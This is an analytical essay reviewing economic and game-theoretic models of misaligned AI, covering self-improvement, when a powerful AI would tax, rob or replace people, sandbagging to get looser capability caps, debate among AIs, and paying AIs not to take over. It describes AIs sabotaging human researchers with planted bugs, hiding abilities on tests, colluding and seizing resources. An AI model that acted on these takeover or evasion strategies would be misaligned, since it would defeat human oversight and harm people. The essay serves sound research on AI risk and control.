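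In theory, an agent that maximizes perfectly and judges every change by its current goal will keep that goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines agents that fall short of this and finds that incomplete knowledge doesn't corrupt their goals, but imperfect optimization can make their alignment deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it remains an open question how well such requirements hold up when language-model systems repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

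An unstable goal protects people only if the AI notices the instability. If an AI's goal drifts from making paperclips to making staples without the AI realizing it, the AI still has a use for everyone's resources. Gans's conclusion therefore requires that the AI face a real control problem and foresee it.

### Passing on the goal

The paperclip AI might instead build a specialist whose goal is to deliver resources for paperclips. Gans replies that the specialist would have to become unnecessary once it finished, because if it saw any chance of being needed again, it would refuse to switch itself off and might keep using resources to gain power. This shows that the two AIs' interests would conflict, but not that the paperclip AI would lose everything. If the specialist seized 100 units and wasted 90, a paperclip AI that could get only 5 by trade would still prefer the remaining 10.

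In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Gans's work, one participant raised the simpler objection that the AI has code describing its goal, and copying this code should be much easier than turning human values into code. Another answered that having such code doesn't mean having it in a module that can be removed and reused.

Salib presents both sides of this exchange. Suppose an AI's code credits it only for paperclips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that code would get credit only for its own paperclips, so it would be a stronger rival. The AI could avoid this by having both systems optimize one shared score. But training might not have taught the first AI to care about the score. If it earned rewards by bending metal, it may now value bending for its own sake, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that. The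 first AI would then regard its successor as a failure even though the successor makes more paperclips.

Salib describes a real case of this error, in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. To pass on its actual goals, an AI trained like this would need to read them from billions of parameters, and the difficulty of doing so is also one of the main obstacles to people aligning AI.

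An exact copy avoids the training problem because it has the same learned goals. Salib objects that those goals probably refer to the AI itself, since training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens anywhere in the world. Copies with the goal "maximize the metal that I bend" are competitors, while copies with the goal "maximize the number of paperclips" are allies.

In the second case Gans's control problem disappears, because the copy has the same interests as the original and is no stronger. There would still be no seizure in his model, but only because nobody in it can form a coalition. If a million copies could combine their strength, they might outrank everyone else without any of them having to trust a stronger AI. So exact copying leads to the catastrophe after all if the goal is impersonal and the copies can cooperate well enough to overpower people.

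### How certain the AI has to be

In his blog post, Gans wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that an AI whose payoff is proportional to the number of paperclips would gamble on a small chance of success. Suppose it can make a million paperclips if it doesn't seek power, a trillion if it gains power and keeps its goal, and none if it loses control. It will seek power if its chance of success is better than one in a million.

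The answer depends on how the payoff grows with the number of paperclips. If the payoff is the square root of that number, the chance has to be better than one in a thousand. If it is the logarithm, the AI will refuse any gamble that might leave it with no paperclips, so Gans is right to require certainty. His formal result doesn't depend on how the payoff grows because it treats losing control as certain.

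The same participant pointed out that people who are unsure whether they have solved alignment can wait for others to solve it, since people's values are roughly similar. A paperclip AI can't rely on others in this way, because nobody else will build a paperclip maximizer. It could still wait for its own methods to improve if it didn't expect people to switch it off first.

### Salib's version of the argument

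Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper, by Gans, that formally analyzed whether AIs would have reason to improve themselves. He praises it but rejects its dependence on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by building power specialists, and that the AI can't solve alignment. His own analysis depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities.

Salib expects AIs first to recognize that a more capable successor could threaten their goals, then to become able to build one, and only later to become able to align it. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI trying to build an aligned successor would probably discover many ways of building a misaligned one first. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if the AIs can decide. They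 might even sabotage human researchers' work to prevent stronger AIs, for example by adding bugs to their code.

The danger returns if an AI solves alignment before people do, because it can then improve itself without risking its goal. Salib thinks people have a realistic chance of solving alignment first while AIs are about as capable as they are, but could lose that chance by making AI more capable themselves. He is less worried about alignment turning out to be easier than self-improvement, since people would then probably solve it soon. Even then, people would have to use the solution before an AI with other goals did.

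This bears on the plan, popular among safety researchers at and around the leading companies, to have AI do the alignment research. Conitzer doubts that people can automate it fully, because building the final automated researcher would itself be their last alignment work. If the research did produce a method for giving a successor any chosen goal, a misaligned AI could use it too and would lose its reason to hold back.

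Conitzer also asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and posed no threat to it, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI would build one more capable than itself. But several companies are now pursuing AI that would, and their systems may build successors simply because people ask them to. Salib limits his argument to AIs that act on goals of their own. It doesn't rule out the danger from systems that improve AI without any awareness of such goals, which he considers serious.

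## When a stronger AI would trade, tax or steal

Gans and Salib describe AIs that hold back because a more powerful AI might turn against them. Thompson rules out that fear by assuming that his paperclip AI, which needs people's zinc, is strong enough to control any AI it employs. He works through four games to find when this AI would still leave people something.

### People can punish theft

In the first game, if the AI steals zinc instead of buying it, people can accept the loss, or their government can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity or internet access. The AI does best if it steals and isn't punished, next best if it trades, and less well if it steals and is punished. People do best when the AI trades.

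Thompson solves the game by starting from people's decision about how to respond to a theft. Suppose a theft would cost people $5 million. If retaking the zinc and punishing the AI would cost $2 million, they would do it, so the AI buys its zinc. If doing so would cost $8 million, they would put up with the loss, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

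This AI decides only whether to steal, not how much. If it could choose the amount, it would do best to take slightly less each time than people would lose by punishing the theft. The threat of punishment would then limit the size of thefts but not prevent them. People might respond by punishing small thefts at a loss to build a reputation for punishing, but that makes sense only if they expect to meet the AI again.

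### People can move to a rival AI

In the second game, the AI is too strong for people to punish, but they can move part of their zinc production to nearby areas controlled by equally strong AIs. The game repeats every year. The AI can trade, take everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. People see what it does and then stay, try to punish it, or flee.

In any one year, the AI gains most by taking everything before anyone has fled. It gains less by skimming, less still by taking what remains after people have fled, and least by trading, because then it has to pay. People like trade best, followed by being skimmed, living under the rival, trying in vain to punish an AI that skims, and staying where the AI takes everything. They threaten to leave forever if the AI ever takes everything, and the threat is credible because they would be better off under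 the rival. A patient AI therefore skims, because taking everything once would lose it many years of income. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Being able to leave gives people only limited protection. An impatient AI takes everything in the first year, before people flee. They also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rival were just as impatient as the local AI and had the same payoffs, it would rob the newcomers too.

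### One AI rules everyone

In the third game, people have nowhere to flee and no moves. Each year the AI can trade, tax or take everything. A tax leaves people enough to make production worthwhile. If the AI takes everything, people produce much less from then on because they expect to lose what they make.

Let *S* be the AI's gain from taking everything the first time, *T* its yearly gain from taxing, and *s* its yearly gain from taking everything once people produce little. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* and that trade yields less than any of these. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the AI taxes if

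*T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*s*,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, the threshold discount factor is 6/9, or about 0.67. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11, so it takes everything. With a factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19, so it taxes. The same condition applies in the second game, with skimming in place of taxing.

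The idea behind this game comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he asked why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who robbed them continually to bandits who raided them and left. The warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, but a "stationary bandit" who monopolizes theft in one place can tax whatever people go on to produce, so he gains when they prosper. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and calls his stake in the whole society's output an encompassing interest. If a ruler collects a third of any rise in income, another dollar spent on policing benefits him as long as it raises total income by more than three dollars.

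Olson's ruler keeps people productive for his own benefit, as a rancher keeps cattle, and sets whatever tax rate brings in the most revenue. Suppose output falls steadily from 100 with no tax to zero with a tax of 100 percent. Revenue is then highest at a rate of 50 percent, where people produce 50 and keep 25. Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest might enslave people, but argues that it would still leave them enough to stay productive.

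Real dictators may not fit the stationary bandit theory. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power instead of revenue, and that a stationary bandit may resist liberalization because he fears that a richer, freer society will overthrow him. The first objection is weaker for a paperclip AI, which by assumption wants power only to make paperclips. The second may be stronger, because prosperous people could use their wealth to build a rival AI.

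### How patient the AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. But it might still expect to lose its position. If it values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's and faces a 30 percent chance each year that someone displaces it, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is below the threshold of 0.67, so it takes everything. Olson similarly argues that an autocrat who expects a brief reign gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield during that reign would be less than its value. A resistance movement that threatens the AI without defeating it could therefore make people worse off.

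Some researchers have proposed AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson also warns against this approach, because these AIs take everything in the third game. However, the warning applies to an AI that is already powerful, and a short horizon might stop an AI from trying to become powerful.

Thompson suggests that a patient AI could promise a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share so that people would invest more. Nobody could punish it for breaking the promise, so people would have to rely on its interest in their future output.

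### The AI has only one chance

The fourth game adapts Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can take from people only once, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no encompassing interest in what people produce later.

People move first, producing either a large surplus for trade or only enough to live on. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. It gains most from stealing a surplus, then from trading for zinc, then from ignoring people, and least from stealing subsistence goods. People most prefer to trade, then to be left alone with a surplus, then to be left alone at subsistence. Losing their subsistence goods is worse for them, and losing a surplus is worst.

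If people produced a surplus, the AI would steal it, so they produce only enough to subsist and offer to make zinc later if the AI pays now. The AI can't steal this zinc because it doesn't exist yet. Let *E* be the value of the zinc to the AI on delivery, *I* its gain from ignoring people, and β the weight it puts on the later stage. The AI pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*. If *E* = 6 and *I* = 3, β must be at least 0.5. A less patient AI ignores people, and they remain at subsistence. Once the AI has paid, people keep their promise because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have.

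A patient AI taxes people in the third game but leaves them with the gains from trade in the fourth, an exception to Thompson's claim that people's welfare gets worse with each extension of the model. This result depends on the assumption that the AI can seize people's goods if they break their promise, but can't take its payment back if they keep it, because the game ends. That is reasonable if the AI pays with food that people eat at once. If it pays with machines, an AI this strong could collect the zinc and then take back the machines, and people who expected this would refuse the deal.

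### When people's land is worth more than their output

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) complained that there were too few serious models of AI doom and welcomed the paper as a contribution to the literature, though not a definitive one.

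The conclusion also depends on a fourth condition, that people's output remains worth having. In the third game, the best long-term use of people's land and energy is to let them keep producing zinc. None of the four games lets the AI remove people and use their land and energy itself, perhaps for solar panels and automated mines, for a yearly gain of *R*.

If the AI loses nothing by removing people, replacing them is worth *R*/(1 − δ) and taxing them is worth *T*/(1 − δ), so replacement is better than taxing at every discount factor once *R* exceeds *T*. Replacement is also better than taking everything from people and leaving them alive if δ is above (*S* − *R*)/(*S* − *s*). If *R* = 5 and the other numbers are as before, that threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56. A less patient AI does better by taking everything and leaving people alive.

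Removing people would probably cost something, since they might fight back. The table shows each option's value to the AI with no removal cost and with an upfront cost of 20.

| Discount factor | Tax | Take everything | Replace people, no cost | Replace people, cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 500 | 480 |

With the cost included, the AI takes everything if its discount factor is below 0.67, taxes if it is between 0.67 and 0.95, and replaces people if it is above 0.95. So greater patience protects people only until the discount factor reaches 0.95. Thompson argues that a digital mind would be extremely patient, which would put his AI in the range where it replaces people.

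*R* and *T* could also vary over time and between places. Thompson holds the gain from taxing constant, but *R* would rise as the AI's technology improved, so an AI could tax people until *R* overtook *T*. It might also cover sunny plains with solar panels but keep taxing people in cloudy valleys.

Moving to a rival wouldn't help if the rival also had a better use for the land. People could offer the AI something to let them stay, but it would have to be worth more to the AI than *R*. A credible punishment would still deter the AI, though Thompson assumes in the later games that people can no longer impose one.

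People's output can be too small to give anyone an encompassing interest in them. Olson writes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them.

### The argument from comparative advantage

Thompson gives a reason to expect people's output to remain valuable. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power could be worth even more for designing nanomachines, in which case it would do better to leave the zinc to people. Thompson is applying comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo.

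Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the principle with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain even though Freedonia is faster at everything, because Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes than Freedonia does.

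*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies this to a world where AI is better than people at every job. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in engineering, it makes sense to use it there and have the doctor see the patient. Smith argues that this would remain true however much computing power there was, because a richer economy would have ever more valuable uses for it.

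Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. The supply of computer chips is such a limit, but people and AI both need land and energy. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith wrote that the economic danger was AI using up the land and energy people need, and he favored legal limits on data centers. Such laws work only if a government can enforce them against the AI, as in Thompson's first game.

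### Why gains from trade don't guarantee survival

Comparative advantage implies that people can gain from trading, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which output is

*A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor by people and AIs, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents are positive and sum to 1, and the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by 1000^(−*c*). With *c* = 0.1, they fall by half unless better technology makes up for it.

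Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. Wages could then fall to what it costs to run an AI, which may be less than a person needs to buy food. He guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, he adds, although an AI that controlled everything could take those too.

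A taxing AI can also gain only a limited amount from people's work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work. An AI wouldn't give up more than that to keep a worker, because it could use the computing power to do the job itself. Its gain could be smaller still if people need supervision. A participant in the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

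The post itself raises the more basic objection that Ricardo's model measures each country's gain from trade against being left alone, which assumes that each country can refuse to trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide work between the countries efficiently, but the Portuguese might not benefit. Horses also worked for their owners without ever agreeing to a trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have guarantees against seizure, but that trading adds no security for people without them.

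This objection doesn't refute Thompson's third game, where instead of trading, the AI keeps people productive for its own benefit, as the dictator might. But the AI would do this only if people were the most valuable use of the resources that keep them alive. The hot dog example assumes that Sylvania's workers will go on existing whatever happens, whereas an AI choosing between zinc miners and solar panels would have to decide whether to keep the miners alive.

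### An AI that needs nothing from people

Korinek's talk *The economics of transformative AI* describes an economy that can run well without people. In Thompson's fourth game, the AI may have little to gain from people. When they have almost nothing for it to steal, it ignores them because its energy and attention are worth more elsewhere. In that game, ignoring people means leaving them the land and resources they live on.

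Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to take even those. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its income by that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault wouldn't give someone $77 merely because he could afford it, and he would pay $77 for a cookie only if he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. In terms of *R* and *T*, it doesn't matter that *R* is tiny compared with the AI's total income. People are safe only if their output is worth more to the AI than what it could make with the same sunlight, or if taking the sunlight would cost too much.

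Lowenstein's *The Obsolescence of the Horse* offers a precedent. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep using huge amounts of land to grow their feed.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* includes a reply that people differ from horses because they can use technology, and because they own the AIs and will spend the proceeds on things people make. People's ability to use technology could keep *T* high for a long time, but ownership no longer sets them apart from horses if an AI takes control of what they own.

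Lowenstein's history also suggests that a long period of rising demand for people's work would be weak evidence of safety. In the nineteenth century, railroads increased the demand for horses, because horses carried the growing traffic on short trips to places the tracks didn't reach. Some people had expected railroads to make horses obsolete, but demand collapsed only when trucks, tractors and better roads could replace horses in nearly all their work.

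## Contracts with an agent more capable than its principal

In most of Thompson's games, nobody is strong enough to stop the AI. Economists more often study agents who are bound by a contract but know more, or can do more, than the principal who wrote it. A company that gives an AI a budget and a list of permissions is in the position of that principal as long as the AI can't get around those limits.

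### Does agency theory predict disaster?

An agent with private information can often earn more than the least it would have accepted. Economists call the excess an agency rent. Suppose a new roof is worth $20,000 to a homeowner, and a roofer's costs are equally likely to be $6,000 or $10,000. Only the roofer knows which. If the homeowner offers $10,000, the roofer always accepts and the homeowner gains $10,000. If the homeowner offers $6,000, the roofer accepts half the time and the homeowner gains $7,000 on average. So the homeowner offers $10,000, and a roofer whose costs are $6,000 keeps a rent of $4,000.

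Now suppose the better roofers improve and their costs fall from $6,000 to $2,000. The homeowner still does best by offering $10,000. These roofers' rent doubles to $8,000, but the homeowner is no worse off.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson uses research on principal-agent problems to dispute a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AIs become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing complaints to the police, and people gradually lose control of society. Hanson takes this to mean that losses from delegation will grow so fast as AIs improve that people end up far worse off. He thinks it more plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value agents produce. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide what they do, when results are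 noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when they can coordinate. But Hanson says they haven't found that smarter agents make delegation harder, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are modest.

The principals in principal-agent models are usually as rational as the agents. A homeowner hiring a roofer, for example, doesn't know the roofer's costs but does know that the roofer can only accept or refuse the job. If the roofer could also steal from the house, and the homeowner hadn't thought of this, the homeowner could lose everything in it. Economists have little reason to publish that result, since it follows directly from the assumption. The lack of such disasters in the literature is therefore weak evidence about an AI that can think of actions its principal can't, and no evidence that such actions exist.

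Most of the models also assume that somebody enforces the contract. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and he suspects that the child does better with more capable agents. Edward V of England inherited the throne at twelve, in 1483, and lost it within three months to his uncle, the Lord Protector, because nobody could make his uncle carry out his duties. If contracts with AIs began to fail in this way, people might notice and stop using AIs, but only if the first failures were small enough to recover from.

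Even ordinary rents could matter if AIs saved them. Hanson mentions the well-known concern that AIs could accumulate capital until they collectively control most of it, though he distinguishes this from Christiano's fear. People could gain from every contract, as the homeowner does, and still end up with a small share of the world's wealth.

### What a cap on the agent's choices can achieve

A principal can also limit what an agent may choose instead of paying it to choose well. Suppose an AI decides how much computing power to give each of a company's projects. The right amount for a project, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 unit. The AI knows θ, but the manager doesn't. If a project gets *a* units, the company loses (*a* − θ)². The AI aims for θ + *b*, so it overshoots by *b*.

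A manager who doesn't use the AI does best by giving every project 0.5 units, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the AI chooses freely, the loss is *b*² on every project.

The manager can do better by setting a cap, *m*. The AI reaches the cap whenever θ is above *m* − *b*, and all of those projects get *m* units. The best single amount for a group of projects is their average θ, so the best cap satisfies

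*m* = (*m* − *b* + 1)/2,

which gives *m* = 1 − *b*. The average loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Overshoot, *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if the AI chooses freely | Loss without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

With *b* = 0.4, the AI does more harm than good if it chooses freely, but the cap makes it slightly useful. Delegation is worthwhile only if *b* is below about 0.29 without a cap, or below 0.5 with one. Once *b* reaches 0.5, the AI asks for at least 0.5 units for every project and always gets the capped amount, so the manager gains nothing from its knowledge.

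Hanson's claim holds in this example. If *b* stays the same, the manager gains when the AI knows more about θ, and with the right cap the manager never does worse than without the AI. But the example assumes that the manager knows *b*, that the AI can't exceed the cap, and that computing power is the only thing the AI can misuse.

### When both aims and abilities are unknown

The manager's position is harder if AIs differ in both *b* and ability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this case using the same loss function. Its main assumption is that an AI can hide an ability by failing a problem on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but can't fake an ability it lacks. Sandbagging matters because leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have policies that make a model's release depend on its measured capabilities.

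In their model, the manager tests an AI and then sets a cap based on its score. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a weaker one, which can allocate at most 0.95 units to a project, or a more capable one, which can allocate 1.

Suppose first that the more capable AI is less biased, with *b* = 0.1 against 0.4 for the weaker one. The manager can set its preferred caps, 0.9 for the more capable AI and 0.6 for the weaker one, because sandbagging would only get the more capable AI a tighter cap and the weaker one can't pass the harder test. The average loss is 0.042, the same as if the manager had known from the start which AI it had.

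If the more capable AI is instead more biased, the manager would like to give it the tighter cap, but the AI would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with ability, the manager can do no better than set one cap for all AIs and ignore the test scores. Here that cap is 1 minus the square root of the average *b*², or 0.71, and the average loss is 0.047. When AIs of middling ability are the most biased, the best rule puts some AIs under one cap but gives more freedom to those that prove very capable.

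Sandbagging does little damage in this example, but a mistake about which AIs are more biased does more. If the manager believes that more capable AIs are less biased and the opposite is true, the more capable AI gets a cap of 0.9 when its bias is actually *b* = 0.4. The loss is then 0.10, which is higher than if the manager didn't use that AI. The manager has to learn how bias varies with ability from something other than the test scores.

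Uncertainty about an AI's bias also raises the expected loss. If the AI chooses freely, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. For an AI whose *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the loss is 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.085. A manager can therefore loosen the cap when training lowers the average bias or when research into how AIs work makes the bias easier to predict. Bergemann and colleagues find that each kind of progress makes the other more valuable.

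They are more optimistic about groups of AIs. If AIs hold different beliefs about one another, a designer can reward each for accurate reports about the others and achieve any outcome, because rewards to an AI can be free and unlimited. This works only if the AIs care more about the designer's rewards than about whatever else they want. The proof also shows only that honest behavior is one equilibrium, and doesn't rule out another in which the AIs collude.

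### Limiting what the AI can influence

Sometimes the AI only gives advice, and the principal has to decide how much of it to rely on. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who uses an AI to decide which patients should get a risky treatment. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each mistaken one −1, and leaving a patient untreated 0. The AI's objective is either to help or to do as much harm as possible.

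Suppose the designer knows that 40 percent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The designer then gives the AI information that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, such as whether they have a certain gene. In the best case, exactly the smaller group needs treatment, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same group needs treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in it does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

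The designer can limit the damage by using information that singles out a smaller group. If the groups contain 19 and 81 percent of patients, the AI can't persuade the designer to treat the larger one, because more than 40 percent of all patients would have to need treatment. The AI can at most get the smaller group treated, so the payoff lies between −0.19 and 0.19. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best compromises generally have this form, letting the AI identify rare groups in which many people need treatment while the designer lumps everyone else together.

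So even if the designer can't tell a friendly AI from a hostile one, they can decide how much to put at risk. As with the cap, the protection comes from things the AI can't change. The AI can lie about which patients need treatment, but not about how many do or how large the groups are, and the designer makes the final decision.

### Why delegating everything is so demanding

These restrictions would be unnecessary if a principal could safely leave every decision to an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some technical assumptions, this requires nearly perfect alignment. A principal who learned exactly what the AI believes and wants would have to agree with how it ranks every pair of actions. If they disagreed about even one pair, the principal shouldn't let the AI choose between those two actions.

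An AI can fail the theorem's test and still cause little loss. For example, an AI that would rather give a project 0.01 units too much than the right amount fails, but letting it choose freely causes an average loss of only 0.0001. Herrmann and colleagues agree that limited delegation can be worthwhile, and compare it to hiring a financial adviser who charges higher fees than the client would like.

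They also show that a principal can gain from delegating to an agent it disagrees with. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it. A badly underconfident forecaster gives a 60 percent chance whenever rain is certain and 40 percent whenever it is impossible. At any odds, the forecaster's choice is at least as good as the person's own. But anyone who knew that the forecast was 60 percent would know that rain was certain and would want to take some bets that the forecaster would refuse.

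The harder problem is that a more capable AI also faces different decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give as examples manipulation techniques that people don't have and high-stakes automated negotiations. An average loss measured on computing budgets is weak evidence about the losses from such decisions.

### Debate between superintelligent agents

If a principal can't check an AI's answer, one option is to have several AIs debate it. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers a question with two possible answers, where all the AIs know the right one but the person doesn't. The AIs announce their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over several rounds, and the person chooses. The person takes the evidence at face value, ignoring that the AIs selected it. Each AI's main goal is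 to be picked by the person, and the AIs with the winning answer are equally likely to be picked.

Suppose the AIs would also slightly prefer the person to be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to support with evidence. With two AIs, the truth wins a tie. If the first lies, the second can tell the truth and win alone, so the first tells the truth. The second would then lose by lying, so it tells the truth too. With three AIs, the majority always wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result, and it prefers the lie, so the first two anticipate this and all three lie.

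Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues for any number of such AIs. An even number tell the truth and an odd number lie. The reverse holds if the AIs slightly prefer the person to be right but the falsehood is easier to support. In both cases, an even number of AIs give the answer that is easier to support, and an odd number give the answer they prefer.

Debate can therefore get true answers from mildly hostile AIs, but the designer has to know whether to rely on the evidence or on the AIs' preferences. The results also require those preferences to be much weaker than the AIs' wish to be picked. A paperclip maximizer would care about being picked only if that led to more paperclips.

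### Paying an AI not to take over

A contract could also make cooperation worth more to an AI than an attempted takeover. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover would succeed with probability *p*. Success would give it everything, failure would leave it with nothing, and people offer it a guaranteed share *x* if it cooperates. If its utility from a share *x* is *x*^*k*, it cooperates when *x* is at least *p*^(1/*k*).

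| Chance of success | Share needed if utility is *x* | Share needed if utility is √*x* | Share needed if utility is *x*^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An AI with a low *k* is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a smaller certain amount to a gamble with a higher average. Such an AI will accept a small payment when takeover has even odds of success, but it requires much more as takeover gets easier or if it doubts that people will pay. If the AI in the last column thinks takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and payment has a 51 percent chance of arriving, it needs a promise of 82 percent of everything.

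The philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to have a utility function that solves this problem by having an upper limit. If *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility is

1 − e^(−α*w*),

where a higher α means more risk aversion. They use α = 0.01 as an example. This AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Since its utility can never exceed 1, the whole universe is worth hardly more to it than $1,000. With a 50 percent chance of success and a 51 percent chance of payment, it cooperates for about $394. If it discounts future income by 10 percent a year, this amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

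An AI with constant absolute risk aversion has the same attitude to a given gamble however rich it is, so paying it wouldn't make it more willing to take it. An AI with utility *x*^0.1, by contrast, becomes more willing to risk a given sum as it gets richer.

The level of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. With α at one millionth, the AI needs about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be an affordable price for a superintelligence's work. But an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

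Payment could also discourage sandbagging. Suppose a safety task would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. An AI that values resources linearly would want nearly 2 percent of the universe in return. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that their example AI would want $1.99. They also propose paying AIs to reveal their real goals, which researchers could study.

Extreme caution also has drawbacks. Thornley and MacAskill concede that a risk-averse AI might refuse any instruction that it thinks carries a tiny risk of catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They recommend having such an AI follow instructions within limits rather than giving it the goal of maximizing welfare.

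### Whether the promises are credible

The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and people have some difficulty making their promises believable. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and they and their users will probably make fake offers to AIs, so an AI may suspect that any offer is a test. If the payment is many years away, the AI may also doubt that the people who promised it will still be able to pay.

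Thornley and MacAskill's main remedy is to pay AIs small amounts from the start, so that developers can build a long record of keeping their word. Developers could also set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, or governments could let AIs own property and make contracts. A good record would also help developers compete with rival bidders. If the AI sees a 51 percent chance that its developer will pay it $394 and a 50 percent chance that a stranger will give it the universe, it stays with the developer.

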